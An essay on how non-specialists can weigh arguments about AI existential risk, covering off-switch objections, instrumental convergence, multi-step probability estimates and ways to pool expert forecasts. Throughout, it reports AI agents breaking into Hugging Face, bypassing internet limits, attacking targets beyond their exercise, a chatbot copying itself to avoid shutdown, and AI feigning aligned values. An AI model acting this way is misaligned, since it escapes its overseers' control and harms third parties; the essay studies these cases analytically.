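An argument that one has only heard is easy to misstate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, and reports that 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Listeners have to supply the missing premise, and an unsympathetic listener may supply a silly one.

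The reader can test these explanations in an evening by finding the argument in a defender's own words, checking that it includes the step he objects to, and searching for a reply to his objection. In the invented example below, he has a 10% chance of overlooking a misstatement when he compares the argument with the original, and a 20% chance of missing a reply that exists.

| Explanation | At first | After the wording matches | After he also finds no reply |
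| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defenders missed the flaw | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| Defenders have a reply | 45% | 82% | 47% |
| He misstated the argument | 50% | 9% | 26% |

The critic who finds no reply to his objection now has five times as much reason to think he has discovered something, but he is still probably wrong. If he does find a reply, he has to judge whether it works, because defenders of bad arguments write replies too.

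A non-specialist can also check whether well-informed critics raise the same objection. Philosophers such as Gallow and Thorstad, who have argued in print against parts of the case for AI risk, have good reason to use the best objections they know. If they leave out one that takes ten minutes to find, they probably know of a good reply to it.

But people can have too much faith in replies they haven't seen. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher recalls knowing the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assuming that colleagues must have had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, the researcher concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, so most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence.

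### Arguments that are easy to refute

Some arguments are easy to refute. The best sign is a fault that anyone can check and that informed people who accept the conclusion admit. For example, people sometimes argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so more intelligent machines would control ours. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes the danger very seriously but points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. This refutes the general rule that the more intelligent species is always in control, though Carlsmith still finds the comparison with chimpanzees suggestive.

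A reader can also refute a piece of evidence by checking where it came from. Hinton has described a test in which a chatbot that was about to be shut down tried to copy itself, and concluded, "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, given it an email saying that the company no longer wanted this and was therefore shutting it down, and spelled out how it might copy itself. The test is therefore poor evidence of a survival instinct like ours. But when the magazine asked Hinton about this, he argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. That argument doesn't depend on the test, so it needs a separate answer.

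Sceptics make checkable mistakes too. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Zoellner starts from a prediction market's 13% and counts the arguments he considers weak as one "bit" of evidence, which doubles the odds. He says the result is 30%, but it is 23%. The mistake makes the arguments look stronger than his assumptions imply, so correcting it helps his case. A reader who finds an error should check which side it favours and how much of the conclusion depends on it.

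Zoellner's estimate also shows that a low opinion of the arguments may not settle whether the risk is important. He calls his probability of doom very low and puts it at 2–20%. Several readers replied that a probability in that range would still make AI one of the most important problems in the world.

### "We can turn it off"

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, responded to the idea of AI causing human extinction by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He then asked whether people would simply turn the computers off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one version of a wider argument that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. In this argument, people can decline to build it, refuse it weapons, keep control of the energy and chips it needs, or switch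 it off.

Schmidt's answer works only if people notice in time, the switch still works, and whoever controls it is willing to use it. Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that people would notice in time. A system with long-term aims might behave well for years after its release, because openly seeking power wouldn't yet be worth the risk of being caught. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the other two conditions. A superintelligent system could keep copies of itself in many places, and power grids and banks might depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do enormous damage.

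This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we could *always* turn AI off, as about a third of the researchers in Field's survey did, but it is less convincing as a proof that we couldn't. Swoboda and colleagues define superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds ours in virtually every domain, and infer that it could outwit anyone trying to turn it off. A sceptic can accept this inference but expect weaker systems to misbehave first, while people can still stop them and learn from the experience. Carlsmith thinks this quite likely. He expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. Even if power-seeking AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, he gave people a 60% chance of preventing a complete loss of control.

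Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about stopping a superintelligence before anyone builds it, but they doubt that companies would recognise the danger or agree to hold back. They note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause called for in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation where Risto Uuk works.

Events in 2026 provide evidence for both sides. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). People did notice the attack, but Hugging Face noticed first, and OpenAI linked its agents to the attack a week after it ended. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents. In September it stopped a training run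 in which an agent had got around limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

OpenAI also shelved the planned release of a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). That is some evidence against the view that companies will never hold back, though it is much easier for one company to delay a release than for all of them to agree to hold back. The off switch works for now, but Schmidt's confident claim that people would obviously notice what was happening looks weaker than it did in 2016. Schmidt said in 2023 that he feared AI could pose an existential risk, but he was worried mainly about malicious people using it, so his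 change of mind wasn't about the off switch.

### "AI systems are tools without goals"

The best-known source for this dismissal is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and LeCun (2019). They argue that we overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because we confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Orangutans, for example, are intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. Humans and other animals evolved survival instincts through natural selection. AI systems have no such history, so Zador and LeCun conclude that their intelligence can serve whatever goals we choose.

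Zador and LeCun assume that we will give AI goals, so people who cite their article for the claim that AI has no goals have misread it. They deny that AI would have drives of its own. That distinction matters because the main reply to the article is about what a system might do to achieve a goal that people gave it.

Stuart Russell made this reply in an online argument with both of them, preserved in the LessWrong post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the chance of being switched off is p and the coffee is worth 1, leaving the human alone gives the robot an expected reward of 1 − p, and pressing the button gives it 1. Nobody gave the robot a survival instinct, but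 it does better by pressing the button, however small p is.

The mathematics is right, but it assumes that the robot faces no penalty for pressing the button. If the penalty is c, pressing the button benefits the robot only when p is greater than c. Zador objected that people would retaliate against a robot that attacked them, and LeCun objected that designers would put safeguards in the robot's objective. Either would raise c. If the chance of being switched off is 1%, any penalty above 0.01 is enough to protect the human.

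Russell's critics had begun by arguing that AI wouldn't have dangerous drives, but by then they were arguing that engineers could easily prevent dangerous behaviour. To do that, designers would have to set a high enough penalty for every harmful shortcut the system might find. LeCun thought this would be easier than controlling people, because we can alter a machine's objective directly, but Russell thought that designers put the wrong objective into machines all the time.

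LeCun and Russell even cited the same example, Facebook's decision several years earlier to stop choosing posts to maximise clicks. LeCun said this showed that people can correct a bad objective. Russell answered that Facebook had to stop because the objective was wrong, which showed that capable companies make this mistake. Both are right about Facebook. They disagree about whether people could still correct a bad objective in a system more capable than they are, and the example of Facebook's software can't settle that.

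Bengio, trying to mediate, thought the dispute came down to whether we can align AI systems' values with ours. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not be. If he was right, part of the disagreement was about how much risk is acceptable, and no refutation could have resolved that part. TurnTrout, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, thinks the exchange might disorient a newcomer because there is confusion on both sides.

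Current sceptics make a more careful argument. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* separates two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have drives that they carry from one situation to the next and can't give up, whereas digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context. HumanProgress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* similarly concludes that *properly designed* systems need not resist being turned off. Most people who worry about AI would agree, but they doubt that companies know how to design systems properly. The sceptic still has to show that companies know how.

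Grace offers what may be the best reason to expect harmless systems. A goal makes a system dangerous to the extent that the system searches widely for ways to achieve it. A machine built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", could reliably tidy a house without ever searching for new ways to tidy. Customers might prefer such machines, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Short-term goals are also safer, because someone who only wants to win his current chess game has no reason to spend time gathering money and allies.

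### What the agents of 2026 were after

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examines the attack on Hugging Face. It describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

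If METR is right, Zador and LeCun can say that the agents showed no instinct to survive or dominate. But Russell can say that the agents did something harmful and unauthorised while pursuing an ordinary assigned task, as his coffee robot does. The incident therefore weakens the claim that systems without human drives will do only what we intend. However, METR had to infer the motive from what the agents did and wrote, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

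Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports another case, in which the AI company Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) gives rates from a controlled experiment. With its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, a new OpenAI model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of simulated runs. An earlier model did so in 6.3%.

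These incidents refute the claim that AI systems never go beyond what their operators authorise. They are much weaker evidence for the basic case, because systems with narrow, short-lived goals could also behave this way, and the companies had asked these systems to practise hacking. Suppose a reader thinks such incidents had a 90% chance of happening by now if the basic case is sound and a 60% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a credence of 10% to 14%. To establish the basic case, someone would also have to show that AI systems will have lasting goals in serious conflict with ours, and that they could defeat everyone who tried to stop them.

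### "An argument with many steps is improbable"

If an argument has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before, the chance that all six hold is only 26%. Many people think this is enough to answer the case for AI risk, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also distrusted arguments with several steps. Zoellner ignores long lists of claims and asks for an argument that fits in a sentence or two, because every extra detail is another chance to be wrong.

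Carlsmith did the multiplication for his own argument. He estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps hold:

| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
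| Some of those in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which he reported as about 5%. He therefore considered the conclusion improbable, but he called the risk "disturbingly substantive" because a one-in-twenty chance of permanently losing control of the future is a lot. An objection that lowers someone's estimate from near-certainty to 5% is a good objection to near-certainty, but it gives no reason to go from 5% to zero.

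Carlsmith also warned against trusting the 5%. His result ranged from about 1% with low guesses for each step to about 40% with high guesses, and by May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%. Modest increases can double the product, such as raising the two 65% figures to 77% and the two 40% figures to 48%. In 2026 a reader might also be more confident of the first two steps, since AI has improved faster than forecasters expected and companies are already selling agents. Putting each of those steps at 95% and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives about 9%.

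One common mistake when multiplying like this is to forget that each probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened. The fifth step, for example, assumes that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, which people badly wanted to prevent but didn't. If someone instead gives each of six steps an 80% chance without assuming the earlier ones, the chance that all six happen could be anything from 0% to 80%, depending on how the steps are related. Multiplying then gives the right answer only if the steps are independent.

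Carlsmith also notes that a catastrophe could happen without all of his premises being true, so the product of his probabilities is a lower bound. He would have added a percentage point or two for this.

The most interesting reply is that one can divide safety into steps as well. Perhaps humanity survives only if companies recognise the danger, find a way to make AI safe, all adopt it, keep it working as systems improve, stop criminals from removing it, and do all this in time. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%, whereas the first calculation put catastrophe at 26%. They can't both be right, and the arithmetic doesn't show which is wrong. Someone has to judge whether each step is necessary and how probable it is.

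Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, takes the second approach and puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* applies similar reasoning to one part of the case, arguing that any of several advantages, such as speed or skill at mathematics, might be enough for AI to surpass human scientists quickly. AI would stay near the human level for long only if none of these advantages were enough. Eli, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, complains that Carlsmith's framing may bias people towards low estimates, because Carlsmith asks how a catastrophe could happen rather than how we could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely.

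Carlsmith tried to check for this bias by restating his argument as a series of ways in which things could go well. He again got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but he admits that he had grown used to his original six premises, so the check wasn't a strong one. In his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares multiplied three probabilities and got a 77% chance of catastrophe. That requires an average of about 92% per step, whereas Carlsmith's own three-step version has 65%, 35% and 20%. Using fewer steps didn't bring their estimates together, because they disagree about how likely each step is.

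Counting an argument's steps also penalises people for stating them. *Why They Disagree* reports that pessimistic conclusions about AI came with more premises than optimistic or neutral ones. Pessimists might need more assumptions, or optimists might leave more of theirs unstated. A reader of Zoellner's post pointed out that an argument can be long because it explains unfamiliar ideas, and that many of its details aren't necessary premises. Another reader answered that a necessary premise lowers the probability whether or not anyone states it. Both are right, so a fair count includes everything each side needs to be true, stated or not. "It will be fine, because engineers fix problems" is one sentence, but it assumes that the engineers will notice the problem, know how to fix it, and have time.

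### When believers say that every objection has an answer

Some people who expect a catastrophe claim that defenders of the argument have answered every objection. This is at least as ambitious as claiming that the argument is easily refuted, because every answer has to be right. Suppose there are ten objections, any one of which would defeat the argument if correct, and each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. It would be higher if the objections overlapped, but the people making the claim would still have to show that they do.

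Grace's counterarguments are a useful test of whether AI risk arguments are easily refuted. One concerns how closely an AI system's values have to match ours. People disagree about values and most of us don't regard that as a catastrophe, so a system whose values were slightly wrong might be acceptable. Nobody knows how close the match has to be. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out a single component, such as our dislike of boredom, could make the future almost worthless. Grace replies that one could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks terrible. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but AI systems that have learned from photographs hardly ever leave it out.

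Grace's reply weakens the argument that AI couldn't learn our values accurately, but it leaves open whether AI would act on them. A system can know what humans value without adopting those values as its own goals. Grace herself mentions the possibility of a system that understands its situation and only pretends to want what its trainers want.

Gaps like this are a serious problem for anyone nearly certain of doom. Suppose someone lists five requirements for survival and gives each a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones are met. The chance of survival is then about 8%. If approximately meeting each requirement is enough, and the chance of doing so is 85% each time, the chance of survival rises to about 44%. Someone who puts doom above 90% has to be confident that allowing for approximate success would raise the chance of survival very little.

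Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, gives further reasons for doubt in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He distrusts long chains of reasoning that use imperfect concepts, and thinks selection affects which arguments people discover and spread. If a community puts more effort into finding arguments for the risk than against it, believers will have a reply to most objections even if the argument is unsound. Sempere was criticising very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, and his reasons don't show that the risk is negligible.

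*Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* attributes some of a former believer's confidence to language. The same car sounds more like something with intentions when it is called "self-driving" than when it is called "pre-driven". People who say that AI systems "want" or "scheme" should check that their argument still works in plainer terms, and so should people who call every system a "tool".

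### Reasons not to read the argument

Many people reject the case for AI risk without examining any step of it. *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* (Krueger, 2019) collects eight rules of thumb that lead them to do this. David Krueger, an AI researcher who takes the risk seriously, wrote them from the point of view of someone who has barely encountered the arguments.

| Rule of thumb | How it stands in 2026 |
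| --- | --- |
| Only outsiders worry about this, not experts | Lapsed: Hinton, Bengio and many other AI researchers are concerned |
| People who raise alarms about new technology are usually wrong | Still a reason to start with a low estimate |
| Nobody can explain how it would happen | Mostly lapsed: Carlsmith and others have described how, though critics dispute the details |
| It comes from science fiction | Weak: the origin of an idea says little about whether it is true |
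| Nobody can test it | Partly lapsed: researchers can test some steps, but not extinction |
| It is too extreme | Still a reason to start with a low estimate |
| The systems I train are stupid | Lapsed for the leading systems |
| It is too far off to prepare for | Mostly lapsed: specific problems have already appeared, though the date of superhuman AI is uncertain |

The rules are reasonable for deciding what to read. Suppose someone meets 1,000 alarming arguments, of which 10 deserve study, and her rules screen out 95% of the bad ones and half of the good ones. She will study about 55 arguments instead of 1,000, and only about one in 190 of those she skips will have deserved her time. But if someone asks her about one of the five good arguments she skipped, she can truthfully say only that arguments of that kind usually fail and that she hasn't looked at this one, not that she has refuted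 it.

Krueger thinks machine-learning researchers shouldn't refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect. He is less sure that they have any duty to look into AI risk if they have only seen a few headlines about Elon Musk. An official who makes AI policy has a stronger duty than a researcher in either situation, because other people will live with the consequences if her rule of thumb is wrong.

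A senior safety researcher complained that Krueger had deliberately written some of the rules as straw men. The rule about experts, for instance, was already false in 2019, as Krueger acknowledged. Another commenter showed how to improve the rule about testing by dividing it in two. One part is that it is hard to do good research on a problem when you can't test your solutions, a difficulty that had kept the commenter out of AI safety for years. The other is to believe only what someone has already verified, which would stop us from preparing for anything new, however good the evidence that it was coming.

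Every past prediction of human extinction has been wrong, but nobody would be here to count a correct one, so the record would look the same however dangerous the world had been. Failed predictions of smaller disasters are better evidence, because people would have survived to record the correct ones. A sceptic who cites past false alarms as a reason to doubt AI risk should therefore count predictions of accidents, wars and epidemics as well as extinction, and should include the warnings that turned out to be right.

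## Putting a number on acceptance or dismissal

A reader who has found neither a refutation nor a proof that holds up still needs to estimate the risk. Expert estimates are the natural place to start, but they differ widely. By the end of the adversarial collaboration in 2023, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The reader can combine these two probabilities into one, which forecasters call *pooling*, but the result depends heavily on the method.

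The medians from 2023 are old, but they are still a better pair than the closest newer figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median expert put this at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. That event is far less severe than the extinction or million-year collapse that the collaboration asked about. The institute's summary also gives only the experts' answers to the survey question, so there is no opposing group to pool them with.

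### Two ways to average

The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%.

The other common rule uses odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, or 0.0012. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

Those are odds of about 1 to 58, or a probability of 1.7%.

On many questions the choice of pooling rule hardly matters. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of estimates of 30% and 80%, where the arithmetic mean is 55% and the geometric rule gives 57%. For AI risk the two results differ by a factor of six, because one of the estimates is so close to zero.

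### The case for the arithmetic mean

The arithmetic mean is correct if one group has roughly the right picture of AI, the other group's estimate adds nothing, and the reader has no idea which group is which. The chance of catastrophe is then half of 20% plus half of 0.12%, or about 10%. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, a statement about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts. If the speaker is equally likely to have meant either, the statement has a 55% chance of being true.

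The LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that the geometric rule can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives a different event a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. By symmetry, each event should get a third. The geometric rule gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. A reader of the post suggested scaling the three numbers up to total 100%, but then the pooled chance of one event would depend on whether anyone had asked the experts about the other two.

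A single extreme estimate can also dominate the result of the geometric rule. One sceptic in the collaboration began at 0.0000001%. Pooling that with 20% gives about 0.0016% under the geometric rule, but still 10% under the arithmetic mean. If the sceptic had good reasons for that number, the geometric answer is better. If he only meant "very small" and chose the number of zeros arbitrarily, that choice has lowered the estimate a thousandfold for no good reason.

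### The case for the geometric rule

The main argument for the geometric rule is empirical. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that it typically beats the arithmetic mean on real-world data, perhaps because low probabilities affect the result more. Readers of the LessWrong post made the same point using results from the forecasting site Metaculus. This evidence can only come from resolved questions, which excludes existential catastrophe.

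One explanation for this record is that random errors distort averages of small probabilities. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.1% could carelessly answer 5%, but he can't err by nearly as much in the other direction, because probabilities can't go below zero. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* describes how such errors push the average towards 50%, and notes that the median doesn't have this problem. Since 20% and 0.12% are medians, they probably already avoid most of this distortion.

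There is also a theoretical argument for the geometric rule. An ideal reasoner would treat other people's opinions as evidence and update on them by Bayes' theorem. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that the geometric rule can match this under certain assumptions. If everyone started from the same probabilities before seeing any evidence, the arithmetic mean can't match it except in trivial cases. But the two groups in the collaboration probably started from different probabilities, because their broader views of the world already differed.

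Another defence of the geometric rule is that extreme forecasts tend to come from better-informed people. One reader of the LessWrong post simulated experts who each see an unfolding process at a different moment. Those who look later know more and are usually closer to 0% or 100%, so the geometric rule does better. But the post gives an example in which the more moderate forecast reflects more information. Most people would give a particular sequence of twenty coin tosses a chance of about one in a million, so someone who gives it 10% is claiming to know something remarkable about the coin. Extinction estimates may be more like this. A person with no special knowledge might say 0.12% about something that has never happened, while someone who says 20% is claiming to know why this time is different.

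The arithmetic mean seems to fit this dispute better. The groups disagree about how the world works, and an outsider can't tell which is right. That is close to the situation where averaging is correct, but the argument isn't strong enough to justify discarding the 1.7%.

A rule that multiplies the odds is easier to rule out, because it assumes the two groups had independent evidence, and they read and discussed much of the same material. Even if their evidence had been independent, the right answer would depend on where they started. It would be 0.03%, lower than either group's estimate, if they had started from even odds, and 2.9% if they had started from 1%.

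### Unequal weights

A reader who trusts one group more can give it more weight. The arithmetic rule multiplies each group's probability by its weight and adds the results. The geometric rule raises each group's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results.

| Weight on the worried group | Arithmetic | Geometric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.1% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.20% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
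| 50% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 18% | 13% |

With the arithmetic rule, a reader gets below 1% only if she gives the worried group less than about 4.4% of the weight, which means she thinks the sceptics are at least 22 times as likely to have the right picture. With the geometric rule, any weight below about 40% is enough. So a person who puts the risk at 0.5% may be almost certain that the sceptics are right, or may only lean towards them and be using the geometric rule.

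A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration gave a reason to favour the sceptics. People who work on AI safety are among the most important people in history if they are right, which makes it hard for them to conclude that they are wrong, while a superforecaster would lose very little by changing his mind. This is a fair point and might justify weighting the sceptics three to one, but 22 to one is much harder to defend, because the superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did. In the earlier tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was also almost uncorrelated with opinions about extinction.

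### What one's own reading has to add

Changing the weights can't take a reader above 20% or below 0.12%. To move outside that range, she needs evidence that the groups' numbers don't already include. The table shows how strong that evidence must be, as a likelihood ratio.

| Starting credence | To reach 90% | To reach 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | about 80 in favour | about 110 against |
| 1.7% | about 520 in favour | about 17 against |

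For example, 90% is odds of 9 and 10% is odds of about 0.11, so moving from one to the other changes the odds by a factor of about 80.

These ratios are easier to judge as accuracy. If a reader is equally good at recognising true and false conclusions, she must be right nearly 99% of the time for her verdict to have a likelihood ratio of 80. A ratio of 17 requires about 94% accuracy, and 520 requires 99.8%. Hardly anyone has shown such accuracy on disputed technical arguments outside their own field.

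An accuracy of 80% would be generous for a non-specialist, and it gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If she started at 10%, her probability would rise to 31% if she accepted the case for AI risk, or fall to 2.7% if she rejected it. If she started at 1.7%, it would rise to 6.5% or fall to 0.4%.

Many small pieces of evidence could together move her further. If each has a ratio of 1.5, she needs 11 to get from 10% to 90%, and 12 to get from 10% to 0.1%. They would all have to point the same way, be independent of each other, and be new. If she finds the comparison with more intelligent species convincing, she can't count it again on top of the worried group's 20%, because it is one of the reasons they said 20%. The same goes for the sceptics' observation that the world usually changes slowly.

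The groups couldn't have considered anything that happened after the spring of 2023. If a reader gives the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a credence of 1.7% rises only to 2.5%. A non-specialist can reasonably make that adjustment, and it leaves her far from either extreme.

The starting probability of doom determines which extreme is harder to justify. Starting from 10%, near-certain safety takes slightly more evidence than near-certain doom. Starting from 1.7%, near-certain doom takes 30 times as much evidence as near-certain safety. People who say that only the other side is making an extraordinary claim have usually chosen their starting probability without defending it.

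A reader who trusts the sceptics completely can get close to 0.1% without any evidence of her own, but trusting the worried group can't get her to 90%, because the highest final estimate in that group was 55%. The most confident dismissals put the risk far lower than the median sceptic did. To reach one in a million, she would need a ratio of about 17,000 from the lower starting point, or more than 110,000 from the higher one.

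### Resilience

Two people can hold the same credence and respond very differently to new evidence. The *resilience* of a credence is the degree to which it stays the same when new evidence arrives. Suppose someone has tossed a coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads. She gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads, and if she gets three heads in a row, she will still say 50%. Someone whose coin could have any bias, with every bias equally likely, should also start at 50%, but after three heads in a row he should say 80%.

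A credence of 10% obtained by averaging the two groups is more like the credence about the strange coin, because new evidence can change it considerably. If something happens that was five times as likely on the sceptics' view as on the worried group's, the worried group's weight falls from a half to a sixth, and the credence falls to 3.4%. If the evidence instead favours the worried group just as strongly, the credence rises to 17%.

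The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey shows how much experts expect to learn in the next few years. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in its rapid scenario AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Both groups in the collaboration could become much more worried and still be nearly as far apart, so this result is consistent with the finding that one of the collaboration's best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between them.

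The resilience of a credence matters when the decision can wait. A government that expects to know much more in 2030 has a reason to prefer reversible measures and to fund research in the meantime. If it has to choose today between two irreversible options, only its current credence matters.

People often give a range such as "1% to 10%" to show that they are unsure. It helps if they also explain why, since a range can mean several things. They may be unable to choose between methods, for example, or they may expect to change their minds over the next few years.

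### Whether to use a single probability at all

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's think tank the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, goes further in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) and argues that probability is often the wrong tool for this subject. He thinks probability handles randomness well but ignorance badly, and that most of the uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and the other two are blank. You know of only one star among six sides, so the evidence for rolling a star amounts to 1/6, rather than the 1/3 you might estimate from the sides you have seen. Lohn calls this *Belief*. Two sides are blank, which leaves four that could have a star, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

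He would have experts give three numbers that add up to 1: how certain they are of catastrophe (C), how certain they are of no catastrophe (N), and how much they don't know (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. He divides C by C + N to get a probability.

Very different states of mind can then produce the same probability. An expert who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which is almost all ignorance. Different probabilities can also come from the same Belief in catastrophe. Lohn takes the collaboration's starting medians, 25% for the worried group and 0.1% for the sceptics, and points out that both groups might have a Belief of 0.0005. The sceptics' numbers could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. In that case they would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about how good the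 evidence for safety is. Nobody asked them whether this is so, though it would be useful to know.

Lohn's method still requires choosing a rule. He combines the estimates of two imaginary experts, who put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. The result depends on whether the remaining 85% and 80% are treated as ignorance or as certainty of safety, and on how conflict between the experts is handled. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

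| What the rest of each judgement means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of safety, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of safety, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

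Lohn admits that the techniques can give strange and varied results, and that putting numbers on Belief is as much an attempt to quantify the unknowable as putting numbers on probability.

The conversion back to a probability is also unreliable. His formula gives a 100% probability of catastrophe for an expert who is 15% certain of it and ignorant about everything else, because C is the only evidence. Tammet and colleagues describe another conversion, which divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. For the expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it gives 50% where Lohn's formula gives 25%. Neither is a sensible estimate of the chance of human extinction from someone who claims to know almost nothing about it.

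A reader who gives only Belief and Plausibility, and refuses to give a probability, still has to act. Suppose a safeguard costs 1% of the loss it would prevent. If she buys it, she is acting as though the loss has at least a 1% chance of happening, and if she doesn't, as though the chance is lower. People who make many such decisions without estimating probabilities are likely to make them inconsistently, paying a lot to avoid one danger while ignoring a cheaper way to avoid another.

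Lohn wants people to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Non-specialists can ask themselves both questions. Someone who dismisses the risk may notice that he has found the evidence for danger weak but has hardly any evidence for safety. If she expects catastrophe, a reader may notice that she has been treating the lack of a proven safety method as proof that none will be found.

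### From a credence to a decision

Tammet and colleagues use a standard rule for deciding when to take a precaution. It is worth taking when the probability of the loss it would prevent is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the size of the loss. Their example is an AI system's answer that may be faulty. If there is a 30% chance of a fault, sending the answer to a human reviewer is worthwhile when the review costs 20% of the loss from a fault, but not when it costs 40%.

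A low credence can therefore still justify a precaution against AI risk, depending on what the precaution costs. One that costs 0.1% of the loss is worth taking at a credence of 10%, 1.7% or the sceptics' 0.12%, so people can support it without settling their dispute. One that costs 1% of the loss is worth taking at 10% or 1.7%, but not at 0.12%. If it costs 5%, it is worth taking at 10% but not at 1.7%, so the choice between the arithmetic and geometric rules also matters.

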